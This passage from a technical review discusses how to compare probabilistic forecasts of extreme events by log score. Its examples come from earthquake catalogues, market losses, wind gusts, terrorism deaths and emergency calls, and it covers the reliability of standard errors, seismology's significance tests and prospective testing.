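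Serafini and colleagues also calculated how the improper parimutuel gambling score performs when it ranks forecasts by their winnings against a common reference model. In each cell, a forecast's reward depends on how its probability compares with the average of the competing forecasts. They set the reference at 0.005, five times the higher forecast. When the higher forecast was exactly right, the score favored the lower one 33% of the time and the correct one less than 0.01% of the time. This happens because most cells are empty, and when the reference is too high, the lowest forecast gets the highest reward in each empty cell.

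In a more realistic test, Serafini and colleagues treated an actual five-year forecast for Italy, with 8,993 cells of differing probabilities, as the truth and compared it with rescaled copies of itself. The exact binomial method does not apply in this case, so they used intervals based on a normal approximation. For the log score, nominal 95% intervals contained the true expected difference between 88% and 96% of the time, depending on the scale factor. The intervals for the Brier score were unreliable. The researchers acknowledge that real earthquakes violate the simulations' assumption that cells are independent, and suggest the Diebold–Mariano test as a possible solution.

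Perhaps their most useful advice is to do such calculations before looking at the outcomes. If a comparison has a 70% chance of ending without a preference for either forecast, the analyst can lengthen the test or enlarge the region in advance, or at least avoid taking a non-significant result to mean that the forecasts are equally good.

### When the standard error misleads

Software for Bayesian model comparison often reports a score difference with a standard error computed from the spread of the differences across observations. Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, examined when this standard error is reliable. They simulated 2,000 data sets for each setting, with 16 to 1,024 observations, and compared a regression model with a version with one more predictor. They identified three conditions under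 which the standard error is misleading.

- **The models make similar predictions.** If the extra predictor has no effect, the error in the estimated score difference has a skewed distribution, and in their derivation the skewness approaches −2.8 as the data grow instead of fading. The estimated and true differences are also negatively correlated.
- **The models fit badly because of outliers.** A single observation shifted by 20 standard deviations could bias the estimated difference in either direction.
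- **There are few observations.** Below about 100, the standard error is less reliable and tends to be too small. When the models differ only slightly, even larger data sets are necessary.

When the models predict almost equally well, choosing the wrong one does little harm. Resampling the differences with a Bayesian bootstrap, a common alternative to the normal approximation, had no practical benefit. The normal approximation worked well in some moderately sized problems, such as one with 128 observations and a predictor that had a clear effect.

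Some of these difficulties are specific to leave-one-out validation. Each observation is used to fit the models that predict the others, so the scores are dependent, and no variance estimator is unbiased in general. A separate test window with a single fit avoids this reuse. If the test outcomes are independent and the score differences have finite variance, the ordinary standard error becomes valid as the number of outcomes grows. This standard error measures uncertainty in the comparison of these two fitted forecasts and leaves out the variation from refitting the models to other training data.

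The warning about small samples carries over, because the distribution of the total can be far from normal when there are few test events. Outliers also remain a problem, since one extreme event can dominate both the score difference and its standard error. The question is largely open for leave-future-out validation, where later scores come from models with more training data and the scores depend on one another differently. Sivula and colleagues expect the unequal training sets to matter little in long series, but they call for more research on both points. For grouped data with one joint score per group, they suggest that the number of groups determines how reliable the standard error is. For clustered extremes, the corresponding number would be the count of separate crises or aftershock sequences.

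### The R-, T- and W-tests of seismology

Earthquake testing centres developed three tests of their own for forecasts that give an expected number of earthquakes in each grid cell. All three start from the difference between two forecasts' Poisson log scores, which compares the forecasts only on their expected counts.

The R-test comes from *Earthquake likelihood model testing* (2007). To test forecast A against forecast B, the analyst simulates many earthquake catalogues from A, computes the score difference for each, and rejects A if the observed difference is unusually low. The analyst then repeats the test with the roles reversed. Each test assumes a different forecast is true, so the analyst can reject both. Suppose the expected number of earthquakes is 20 under A and 50 under B, and 34 occur. The chance of 34 or more is 0.3% under A, and the chance of 34 or fewer is 1.1% under B, so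 the R-test rejects both. These rejections are evidence that each forecast fits poorly, but they don't show which one is better.

Bray and Schoenberg (2013), in *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting*, report that such results confused even seismologists who knew statistics well. They describe a related paradox in the L-test, which compares a single forecast's log score with the scores it would get on catalogues simulated from itself. Of five models for California, the one with the highest score on the actual earthquakes also had the lowest p-value. This can happen because a forecast that concentrates its probability in a few places has a higher expected score on its own simulated catalogues than a vague forecast has on its own, so its actual score can fall further below the expected one.

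Rhoades, Schorlemmer and colleagues (2010), in *Efficient testing of earthquake forecasting models*, introduced the T-test and the W-test as alternatives that treat the two forecasts symmetrically. Both use the information gain of A over B for each earthquake $i$, which *Forecasting the rates of future aftershocks of all generations* (2019) writes as

$$\ln\frac{\lambda_A(i)}{\lambda_B(i)}-\frac{\hat N_A-\hat N_B}{N}.$$

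Here $\lambda_A(i)$ and $\lambda_B(i)$ are the two forecasts' rates for the cell where that earthquake occurred, $\hat N_A$ and $\hat N_B$ are their total expected counts, and $N$ is the observed count. The T-test is a t-test of whether the mean gain is zero. The W-test is a Wilcoxon signed-rank test of whether the median gain is zero, and is meant for samples too small for the t-test.

*Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024) criticises the T-test for estimating the variance only from cells with earthquakes and for dividing by $N$, which may be zero. If two forecasts each have a constant rate, every earthquake has the same information gain, so the estimated variance is zero and any difference looks significant after two events, although the true variance of the total is $m(\ln\rho)^2$. More generally, if the log ratios have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$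 and the earthquakes are independent, the total has variance $m(\mu^2+s^2)$, but the T-test counts only the $s^2$ part. With $\mu=1$ and $s=0.5$, its standard error is less than half of what it should be. The paper proposes using the score differences from all cells, including empty ones, without dividing by $N$, which turns the T-test into a Diebold–Mariano test.

The W-test assumes that score differences are distributed symmetrically, which is doubtful for extremes. Suppose forecasts A and B have the same expected number of earthquakes, and A scores 0.1 nats higher than B on 18 earthquakes but 3 nats lower on each of two others. A's total score is 4.2 nats lower, yet the W-test favours A with a p-value of about 0.01. This happens because the test uses only the signed ranks of the differences, so it mainly reflects performance on typical events, even though the total log score depends heavily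 on exceptional ones.

All these normal approximations improve as events accumulate. Kagan (2009), in *Testing long-term earthquake forecasts*, proposed using skewness and kurtosis to measure how close a forecast's score distribution is to normal. When both forecasts are constant rates, the skewness of the score difference has absolute value $1/\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the expected number of events. This is 0.16 with 40 expected events and 0.58 with three.

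### What to report

A total score difference is hard to interpret without the number of events, so a comparison should state how many events the test window contained and how many separate clusters they formed. It should also list or plot the score difference for each event, and show the quiet periods between events separately. Readers can then see whether a lead of 6 nats came from 12 modest gains or from one gain of 7 nats and a series of small losses.

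The comparison also needs an interval and the assumptions behind it. Suppose that forecast A gives a rate of 0.1 events a year, forecast B gives 0.2, and five events occur in 50 years. A leads by $5-5\ln2=1.5$ nats. An exact 95% Poisson interval for the expected number of events runs from 1.6 to 11.7. Replacing the observed five with these limits gives an interval of −3.1 to +3.9 nats for A's expected lead. This interval includes zero, so 50 years of data are not enough to tell which forecast is better, and the interval should be wider still if the events cluster.

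Finally, the analyst should repeat the calculation without the largest contribution. If that contribution came from a crisis, it is best to remove the whole block, including its quiet periods. If the ranking reverses, it depends on one episode, and readers should be told. The reduced total is only a sensitivity check and cannot replace the score, because the analyst chose what to remove after seeing the outcomes. An analyst who may discard any events can always make the forecast with the lower rate win. In the example with five events, that forecast is A, and each event reduces its lead by 0.69 nats, so removing one event raises the lead from 1.5 to 2.2 nats and removing all five raises it to 5.

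## Held-out comparisons on real extremes: markets, wind, terrorism and earthquakes

In May 2026, Ross and Markwick used held-out log scores to compare four models of extreme events on market, wind and terrorism data. The models pair each of two Hawkes kernels with each of two models for the marks. The simple kernel is exponential, $h(s)=\beta e^{-\beta s}$. The flexible kernel is a mixture of lognormal curves with a Dirichlet process prior, so the number of curves depends on the data.

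The simple mark model draws every excess from one GPD. In the hierarchical model, the GPD's scale varies between clusters, where a cluster is the stretch of time from one background event to the next. Many clusters contain only a few events, so all clusters share one shape, and their scales come from a common lognormal distribution. Ross and Markwick fitted the kernel to the event times alone, so the sizes of events cannot affect which ones are classed as triggered.

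### A simulation with known answers

They first tested the four models on simulated events over 1,000 time units, with a background rate of 0.1 and each event directly triggering 0.55 more on average. They trained the models on the first 800 units and scored them on the last 200. The long-run rate is $0.1/(1-0.55)=0.222$, so a test window averages about 44 events. They simulated 10 records for each of four scenarios. The table gives the average lead in nats over the simplest model, with standard errors in brackets.

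| True kernel and marks | Flexible kernel only | Hierarchical marks only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, one GPD | 0.04 (0.18) | 0.10 (0.09) | 0.18 (0.16) |
| Exponential, varying scale | −0.18 (0.20) | 2.13 (0.94) | 2.32 (1.32) |
| Mixture, one GPD | 1.70 (0.62) | −0.08 (0.06) | 1.67 (0.55) |
| Mixture, varying scale | 1.92 (0.45) | 0.81 (0.69) | 2.68 (0.87) |

The flexible parts barely worsened the held-out scores when they were unnecessary. The evidence that they help when necessary is good for the kernel but weaker for the marks. With 10 records, an average must be about 2.26 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level. The flexible kernel easily exceeds this threshold in both mixture scenarios. In the second row, the hierarchical marks with the exponential kernel only just exceed it, and the full model does not reach it.

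The standard errors also show that a single test window, which is all an analyst has with real data, is weak evidence for ranking the models. In the last row, a standard error of 0.87 over 10 records implies a standard deviation of about 2.75 nats between individual windows, slightly more than the average lead. If the leads are roughly normal, the full model would score worse than the simplest one in about one window in six, even though it is the only one of the four that can represent both features of the data.

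### Four real records

The real data are daily losses on the S&P 500 from 1951 to 2020, daily closing values of the VIX (an index of expected market volatility) from 1990 to 2020, gusts at High Bradfield in England from 1975 to 1984, and daily deaths from terrorism worldwide from 1968 to 2009. In each record, the most extreme 5% of values count as exceedances. One day in twenty is not very rare, so these scores mostly reflect moderately large events.

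The test set was the most recent ten years of data, or the most recent five for terrorism. Most of the terrorism extremes fell in the last decade, so a longer test set would have left too few for training. This description cannot be right for the wind data, which span at most ten years, because a ten-year test set would have left nothing to train on.

Ross and Markwick scored the test events and the periods without events sequentially, and averaged the likelihood of the whole window over posterior draws. The table gives each model's advantage in nats over the simplest model, which has an exponential kernel and a single GPD.

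| Record | Flexible kernel only | Hierarchical marks only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 4.78 | 10.20 | 13.15 |
| VIX | 28.09 | 11.22 | 31.95 |
| Bradfield wind | 57.37 | 15.38 | 71.14 |
| Terrorism | 5.95 | −0.03 | 6.22 |

The full model has the best score on every record. The size of its lead cannot be compared between records because they contain different numbers of events.

Ross and Markwick give no standard errors for these scores and no counts of test events. If exceedances were as common in the test decade as in the whole record, the S&P 500 test set would hold about 126 of them, and the full model's lead of 13.15 nats would be about 0.1 nats per event. But exceedances cluster, so the true count could be quite different. The test decade also includes the crash of March 2020, and without a score for each event, readers cannot tell whether the lead built up over ten years or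 came mostly from a few weeks.

The lead of 13.15 nats is well above the 3.0 nats needed to reject the simplest model's forecast as the true law. If that forecast were true, a rival fixed in advance would have at most a 1 in 500,000 chance of ever leading by that much. Hierarchical marks alone gain 10.20 nats with the exponential kernel, so most of the evidence is against a constant scale for losses, which was never very plausible for share prices. Passing the threshold does not show that the full model is true, or that it would have the better average score over other decades.

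For terrorism, the hierarchical marks raise the score by 0.27 nats with the flexible kernel and lower it by 0.03 nats with the exponential kernel. Even the larger difference is a likelihood ratio of only 1.3, which is no real evidence either way. We can therefore learn almost nothing about the full model's mark model from its first place on this record.

### A gap of seven nats

Ross and Markwick also scored the marks separately, using the flexible kernel for the times. The two ways of measuring the gain from hierarchical marks should agree, since both models fit the same kernel to the same times.

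| Record | Gain in the mark score | Gain in the combined score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 9.08 | 8.37 | 0.71 |
| VIX | 10.87 | 3.86 | 7.01 |
| Bradfield wind | 15.14 | 13.77 | 1.37 |
| Terrorism | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.14 |

The combined gain is smaller every time, and on the VIX it is barely a third of the gain on marks alone. The paper does not explain this. One possible cause is that the combined score multiplies the densities of times and marks within each posterior draw before averaging. If the draws that best fit the times fit the marks poorly, this average is lower than the product of the two separate averages. For a gap of 7 nats, it would have to be about 1,100 times lower, which is possible only if hardly any draws fit both the times and the marks well.

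Another possible cause is the number of draws. Ross and Markwick fitted the hierarchical marks to only 100 draws of the cluster structure. If they averaged the simple model over many more, the downward bias from few draws would mainly lower the hierarchical model's score. Both explanations are conjectures, but either would mean that a few draws dominate the VIX averages. The Monte Carlo error could then be as large as the 3.86 nats being measured. Reporting the effective number of draws would help to show whether a few do dominate.

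### Times recorded in whole days

Rounded event times may affect the gains from the flexible kernel. The market and terrorism records have one value a day and the wind record has one an hour, so the time between two exceedances is always a whole number of days or hours. The models treat time as continuous, and Ross and Markwick do not discuss the rounding.

A flexible kernel can exploit it by putting a narrow peak at exactly one day. An exponential kernel with $\beta=1$ gives 38% probability to the day-long interval centred on a lag of one day, and its density at exactly one day is 0.37. A kernel that puts the same 38% into a lognormal peak with a log standard deviation of 0.1 has a density of 1.53 there. An exceedance on the following day would then score up to 1.4 nats more with the second kernel, although both give that day the same probability.

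Nobody has shown that this happened here, but the pattern of gains is consistent with it. With one GPD for the marks, the flexible kernel gained 28 nats on the VIX and 57 on wind, but only about 5 on the S&P 500 and 6 on terrorism. High values of the VIX and wind speed tend to persist, so their exceedances often fall on consecutive days or hours. A real difference in clustering could also produce this pattern. Scoring the probability of an exceedance in each day or hour, instead of a density, would distinguish the two explanations. The comparison of mark models does not have this problem.

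### Checking the largest event

Ross and Markwick write that "a predictive likelihood can sometimes hide poor tail behaviour", so they simulated the full model forward over each test window and compared the largest simulated excess with the largest observed one.

| Record | Largest observed excess | Predicted median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 0.113 | 0.045 | 0.019 to 0.124 |
| VIX | 48.95 | 14.45 | 1.52 to 59.80 |
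| Bradfield wind | 41.00 | 34.27 | 14.94 to 71.05 |
| Terrorism | 484 | 635 | 194 to 2,464 |

All four maxima lie inside their intervals, though the S&P 500 and VIX maxima are near the upper end. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because intervals that covered only 75% of outcomes would still contain all four maxima about 32% of the time if the records are independent. The VIX interval is also so wide that few outcomes could have fallen outside it. Ross and Markwick report this check only for the full model, so we can't tell whether the simpler models would have failed it.

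The prior may have a large effect on the tails of the VIX and wind models. It excludes GPD shapes below −0.25, and the fitted shapes for both records are close to this limit. With a shape of −0.25, no excess in a cluster can be more than four times the cluster's scale. Very large predicted maxima must then come mostly from uncertainty about the scales of future clusters. A different limit on the shape might have given different intervals.

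### Gains with standard errors: earthquake magnitudes

*Earthquake magnitude dependence* (Sornette and Petrillo, November 2026) reports most of the information missing from these comparisons. The standard model of earthquake clustering, the epidemic-type aftershock sequence (ETAS) model, assumes that the next earthquake's magnitude does not depend on earlier ones. Sornette and Petrillo tested a law in which it does. The density of an aftershock's magnitude has a kink at the magnitude of the earthquake that triggered it, and falls more steeply above the kink than below.

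They scored only the magnitudes, given each earthquake's time and place, so every model used the same triggering weights. Each model's score was the probability it gave to the reported magnitude to the nearest 0.01, which avoids the rounding problem. They estimated all parameters on southern Californian data from before 2019 and then kept them fixed. The strongest competing model was a smooth law in which aftershock magnitudes also depended on the triggering earthquake, but without a kink.

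| Period | Earthquakes | Lead of the kinked law | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2015 | 15,841 | 22.75 | 7.70 |
| 2019–2022 | 9,568 | 24.84 | 10.46 |
| 2023–2025 | 5,986 | 8.82 | 4.56 |

Sornette and Petrillo developed the method on data from 2019–2022 and set aside 2023–2025 until the end. To allow for clustering, their standard errors treat earthquakes within 1 km and one day of each other as linked, which reduces the 9,568 earthquakes of 2019–2022 to 5,309 groups. The standard errors don't include uncertainty in the fitted parameters.

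In the last row, the two kinds of test differ in how strongly they favor the kinked law. The lead of 8.82 nats is a likelihood ratio of more than 6,000, which easily rejects the smooth law as the true law. But the lead is only 1.9 standard errors from zero, so it is only moderate evidence that the kinked law has the better average score (one-sided p-value 0.0265). The S&P 500 lead of 13.15 nats could be similarly uncertain evidence of a better average score.

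The lead per earthquake is tiny, at 0.0026 nats in 2019–2022 and about 0.0015 in the other two periods. The drop could be due to chance or to choices made while looking at the development data. At either rate, a two-sided 5% test with 80% power would need about 13,000 earthquakes.

Two swarms (bursts of earthquakes without one dominant shock) contained 17.4% of the earthquakes in 2019–2022 but accounted for 59.8% of the kinked law's lead. When Sornette and Petrillo removed the whole map cell containing the swarms and refitted the models, the kinked law still led by 8.68 nats across 6,310 earthquakes. Moving the kink by a quarter of a magnitude unit in either direction lowered its score by about 15 nats, which supports the kink's predicted position.

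Missing data are a more serious worry, because instruments miss many small earthquakes just after a large one, which can make independent magnitudes look dependent. Simulations of this effect did not reproduce the full lead, but two stricter rules for excluding such periods cut it to 7.55 and 8.25 nats.

The scores do not yet show any gain for large earthquakes, although Sornette and Petrillo present the result as a new avenue for forecasting them. Among the 1,110 earthquakes of magnitude 2.5 and above in 2019–2022, the lead over the smooth law was between −1.3 and 1.8 nats, depending on which earlier earthquakes the model used. They acknowledge that larger catalogues are needed.

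### Neural networks against the standard earthquake model

Computer scientists have proposed neural point processes, which replace the fixed formulas of a Hawkes process with neural networks. Researchers had claimed good results on earthquakes for five of these models without comparing them with ETAS. Stockman, Lawson and Werner (2024) made that comparison on Californian data in *EarthquakeNPP*, training on earlier years and testing on later ones.

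| Data set | Smallest magnitude | Test period | Test earthquakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ComCat, all of California | 2.5 | 2007 to January 2020 | 23,059 |
| SCEDC, southern California | 2.0 | 2014–2019 | 14,351 |
| SCEDC | 2.5 | 2014–2019 | 5,466 |
| SCEDC | 3.0 | 2014–2019 | 2,065 |
| White, San Jacinto fault zone | 0.6 | 2017–2020 | 26,914 |
| QTM, San Jacinto fault zone | 1.0 | 2016–2017 | 4,837 |
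| QTM, Salton Sea | 1.0 | 2016–2017 | 4,393 |

Three of the neural models, NSTPP, DeepSTPP and AutoSTPP, have a likelihood and so can receive a log score. Stockman and colleagues split this score into a temporal part, for when earthquakes occur, and a spatial part, for where they occur given the time. ETAS had the best spatial score on every data set. The temporal scores were much closer. Some neural models matched ETAS or did slightly better, but they did worse on the SCEDC data at the higher magnitude thresholds.

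On the ComCat data, the neural models' cumulative scores fell most relative to those of ETAS during the sequences that followed the magnitude 7.2 El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake of 2010 and the magnitude 7.1 Ridgecrest earthquake of 2019. The neural models did relatively well in quiet periods because their background rate can change over time, while that of ETAS is constant. DeepSTPP also beat ETAS during a 2017 swarm near Brawley. ETAS is known to handle swarms poorly because they don't begin with a large shock.

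These neural models probably lose partly because ETAS uses the magnitudes of past earthquakes and they do not. DeepSTPP and AutoSTPP also use only the last 20 events. The comparison shows that these models are worse than ETAS at the most dangerous times, but it is weak evidence against neural networks in general, because a version that received the magnitudes might do much better.

Zhuang and Sornette (2026), in *How to quantify earthquake predictability?*, explain why a few sequences can matter so much. In ETAS, the expected number of direct aftershocks grows as $e^{\alpha m}$ with magnitude $m$, while the frequency of earthquakes falls as $e^{-\beta m}$. The chance that an earthquake's expected number of aftershocks exceeds $x$ therefore falls as $x^{-\beta/\alpha}$. When $\alpha$ reaches $\beta/2$, this number has infinite variance. Beyond that point, extreme bursts dominate the average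 information gain over a constant-rate forecast. A test period without a great sequence can then give a very wrong estimate of the gain, however many small earthquakes it contains.

Stockman and colleagues trained each neural model in EarthquakeNPP three times, and the error bars show how much the scores varied between runs. They do not measure how the ranking might change in another decade. The SCEDC test period had 2,134 earthquakes on its busiest day and three on its median day, so there is much less independent evidence than the number of test earthquakes suggests.

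The study also shows how much a benchmark's design can inflate scores. An earlier benchmark had divided Japanese data into month-long segments and alternated them among training, validation and testing, so models trained on months that followed the test months. It had also dropped the period around the 2011 Tohoku earthquake as an outlier. With a chronological split and that period restored, the information gain over a Poisson process fell from 11.77 to 2.95 nats per earthquake for DeepSTPP, from 12.16 to 2.76 for AutoSTPP and from 11.26 to 1.99 for NSTPP. Both changes were made together, so their separate effects cannot be determined from these figures.

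### What simulated days add

The other two neural models, SMASH and DSTPP, can simulate earthquakes but have no likelihood. Stockman and colleagues evaluated them with consistency tests from the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), an international programme for testing earthquake forecasts. For each day of the test period, a model runs 10,000 simulations of the next 24 hours. It passes that day if the observed number of earthquakes is not extreme among the simulated numbers. Similar tests cover locations and magnitudes.

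ETAS passed the number test on 88% to 96% of days, depending on the data set, and SMASH passed on 69% to 86%. DSTPP passed on 86% to 88% of days in three data sets, but on only 27% in the SCEDC data and 0.5% in the White data, where it forecast far too few earthquakes. These tests check the whole distribution of a day's earthquakes, which an updated score for the next event does not do directly. They also show whether a model forecast too many or too few earthquakes. All three models forecast too few on the busiest days.

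A pass rate gives every day the same weight, so it hides failures on the days that matter most. ComCat's busiest test day, with 1,241 earthquakes, counts no more than a day with none. A model could miss every great aftershock sequence and still pass on 95% of days.

Stockman and colleagues also measured how far each model's daily results were from the uniform distribution expected of a perfect forecast. They describe ETAS as consistently the best, but on the number test DSTPP was closer to uniform in three of the five data sets. This measure is hard to interpret when counts are small. A typical ComCat day has about three earthquakes, and with so few possible counts even a perfect forecast would not give exactly uniform results.

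### Eight regions in one county

A study can have thousands of test events and still have very few independent test cases. *When Context Compensates for Sparse Event History* (Aalaila, Elhamdi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether satellite data help to forecast emergency medical calls in areas of Montgomery County, Pennsylvania, whose own call history the model has not seen. These calls are not extremes, but here too a point-process forecast must be judged from few separate tests. One version of the model used only past calls from the rest of the county. The other also used AlphaEarth embeddings, sets of 64 numbers that summarise satellite and environmental data for each place and year.

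They held out eight regions in turn and forecast one week of calls from each of five dates in July 2020. The 40 test windows averaged 262 calls each. With one week of training data, the version with satellite data assigned the actual calls an average of 5.4 times the density that the version without it did. The factor was 2.4 with two weeks of training data, and with 20 to 104 weeks the density was roughly 10% to 20% higher.

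Aalaila and colleagues state that eight regions are too few for their error bands to serve as formal confidence intervals, and call the bands summaries of the variability between regions. This seems right, and the case for caution is stronger than they suggest, because all 40 windows come from one county around one month and an unusual July could have affected them all.

Their headline factors also leave out the integral of the intensity, so a model can raise them simply by forecasting more calls everywhere. The satellite data helped correct the overall level when the history was short, so part of the factor of 5.4 may come from a higher total forecast. The full log score, which includes the integral, would be a better headline figure. It also favoured the satellite version at every history length in the two regions for which they plot it.

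### Forecasts lodged before the events

All these comparisons are retrospective, because the researchers built or ran their models after the test events happened. A chronological split keeps those events out of the fitting, but researchers can still choose a threshold, kernel or test period that they know will work well, or publish only the comparisons that succeed. In a pseudo-prospective test, such as the 288 monthly forecasts by Li and colleagues, each forecast uses only earlier data, but the researchers still run it after the events. Sornette and Petrillo's test on 2023–2025 comes closer to a real forecast because they had not used those years before, but they did not submit any forecasts in advance. A prospective test requires forecasters to submit the forecast or the complete model before the events occur.

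Earthquake science has the longest record of such tests. In a California experiment from 2006 to 2010, the best long-term forecast was HKJ, a map of smoothed past earthquakes named after Helmstetter, Kagan and Jackson. In 2014, David Rhoades and colleagues combined HKJ with other forecasts, such as maps of ground deformation, and fitted the combinations to the earthquakes of the same five years. Some of these hybrids gained about 0.25 nats per earthquake over HKJ, and one in southern California gained more than 0.5. Five were significantly better than HKJ, even after a penalty for the fitted parameters.

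Bayona, Savran and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California*, then tested 16 hybrids on the 40 earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or above from 2011 to 2020. No hybrid was significantly better than HKJ, though two scored about as well or slightly better. Bayona and colleagues attribute the lost gains to hybrid weights that were not stable over time. The fits had not used any of the 40 earthquakes, but eight happened before 2014, so the test was not strictly prospective for those eight.

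Forty earthquakes are too few to show that the gains had vanished. If a hybrid's true gain were still 0.25 nats per earthquake, a test on 40 independent earthquakes would have 80% power only if the individual gains had a standard deviation below about 0.56 nats. The earthquakes were also not independent, since seven came from three days of the Ridgecrest sequence. The decade was unusually quiet too. Southern Californian hybrids forecast 44 earthquakes, but only 13 and 16 occurred in the two regions tested.

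A few clusters also had a large effect on the scores. HKJ lost about 20 nats in the map cell where three earthquakes struck near Hawthorne, Nevada, on one day in 2016. Bayona and colleagues therefore added a score that counts only whether a cell had any earthquake, which reduced the loss there to about 6 nats. This makes the comparison less sensitive to clusters, but it does not measure how well a forecast predicted the number of earthquakes in each one.

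The largest prospective test so far covers next-day earthquake forecasts. CSEP ran 27 models automatically from August 2007 to August 2018 and stored more than 50,000 forecasts for California. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California*, a 2026 preprint by Bayona, Serafini and colleagues, evaluates these forecasts on 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or above. Models joined at different times and system failures destroyed some forecasts, so the supplement compares the models in separate periods of 27 to 214 earthquakes each.

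There is much less test data for damaging earthquakes. Models for magnitude 4.95 and above had two test periods, with seven earthquakes in one and six in the other. Bayona and colleagues note that the information gains over HKJ "fluctuate dramatically" at the start of each period because there are so few events. A decade of automatic forecasting therefore included fewer large test earthquakes than the hybrid comparison, which was undecided even with 40.

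Even at the lower threshold, a plausible improvement was hard to confirm. Some models learned from earthquakes down to magnitude 2, while otherwise similar models learned only from those of magnitude 3 and above. According to the supplement, the gain from the smaller earthquakes was not significant over 188 earthquakes, though the reason given is that the p-values were below 0.05, presumably meaning above. The study reports information gains per active map cell. The number of active cells is random, and dividing by it has the same drawback as dividing by the number of events.

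In early results reported in *A Decade of Prospective Evaluations of One-Day Seismicity Forecasts for California*, Bayona found that most of the next-day models forecast too many earthquakes, especially in quiet times, but that their forecast locations were consistent with where earthquakes occurred. The log score subtracts the integral of the forecast rate, so the excess lowers a model's score on every quiet day. Bayona suggests that the parameters for how many aftershocks an earthquake triggers may need regular updating, while those for location are more stable.

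The forecasts are now public in a database described in *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts* (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2025), so researchers can compare new models with forecasts that nobody could have adjusted afterwards. *A decade-long pseudo-prospective evaluation of UCERF3-ETAS next-day seismicity forecasts* (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for a newer version of ETAS that also uses information about California's faults. The newer model had a positive information gain over the older models in most periods. During swarms, its gain was zero or negative against models with a component that does not assume a fixed formula, which matches the weakness of ETAS in the Brawley swarm. The comparison somewhat favours the newer model, because its developers could learn from the decade of earthquakes that the older models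 forecast in advance.
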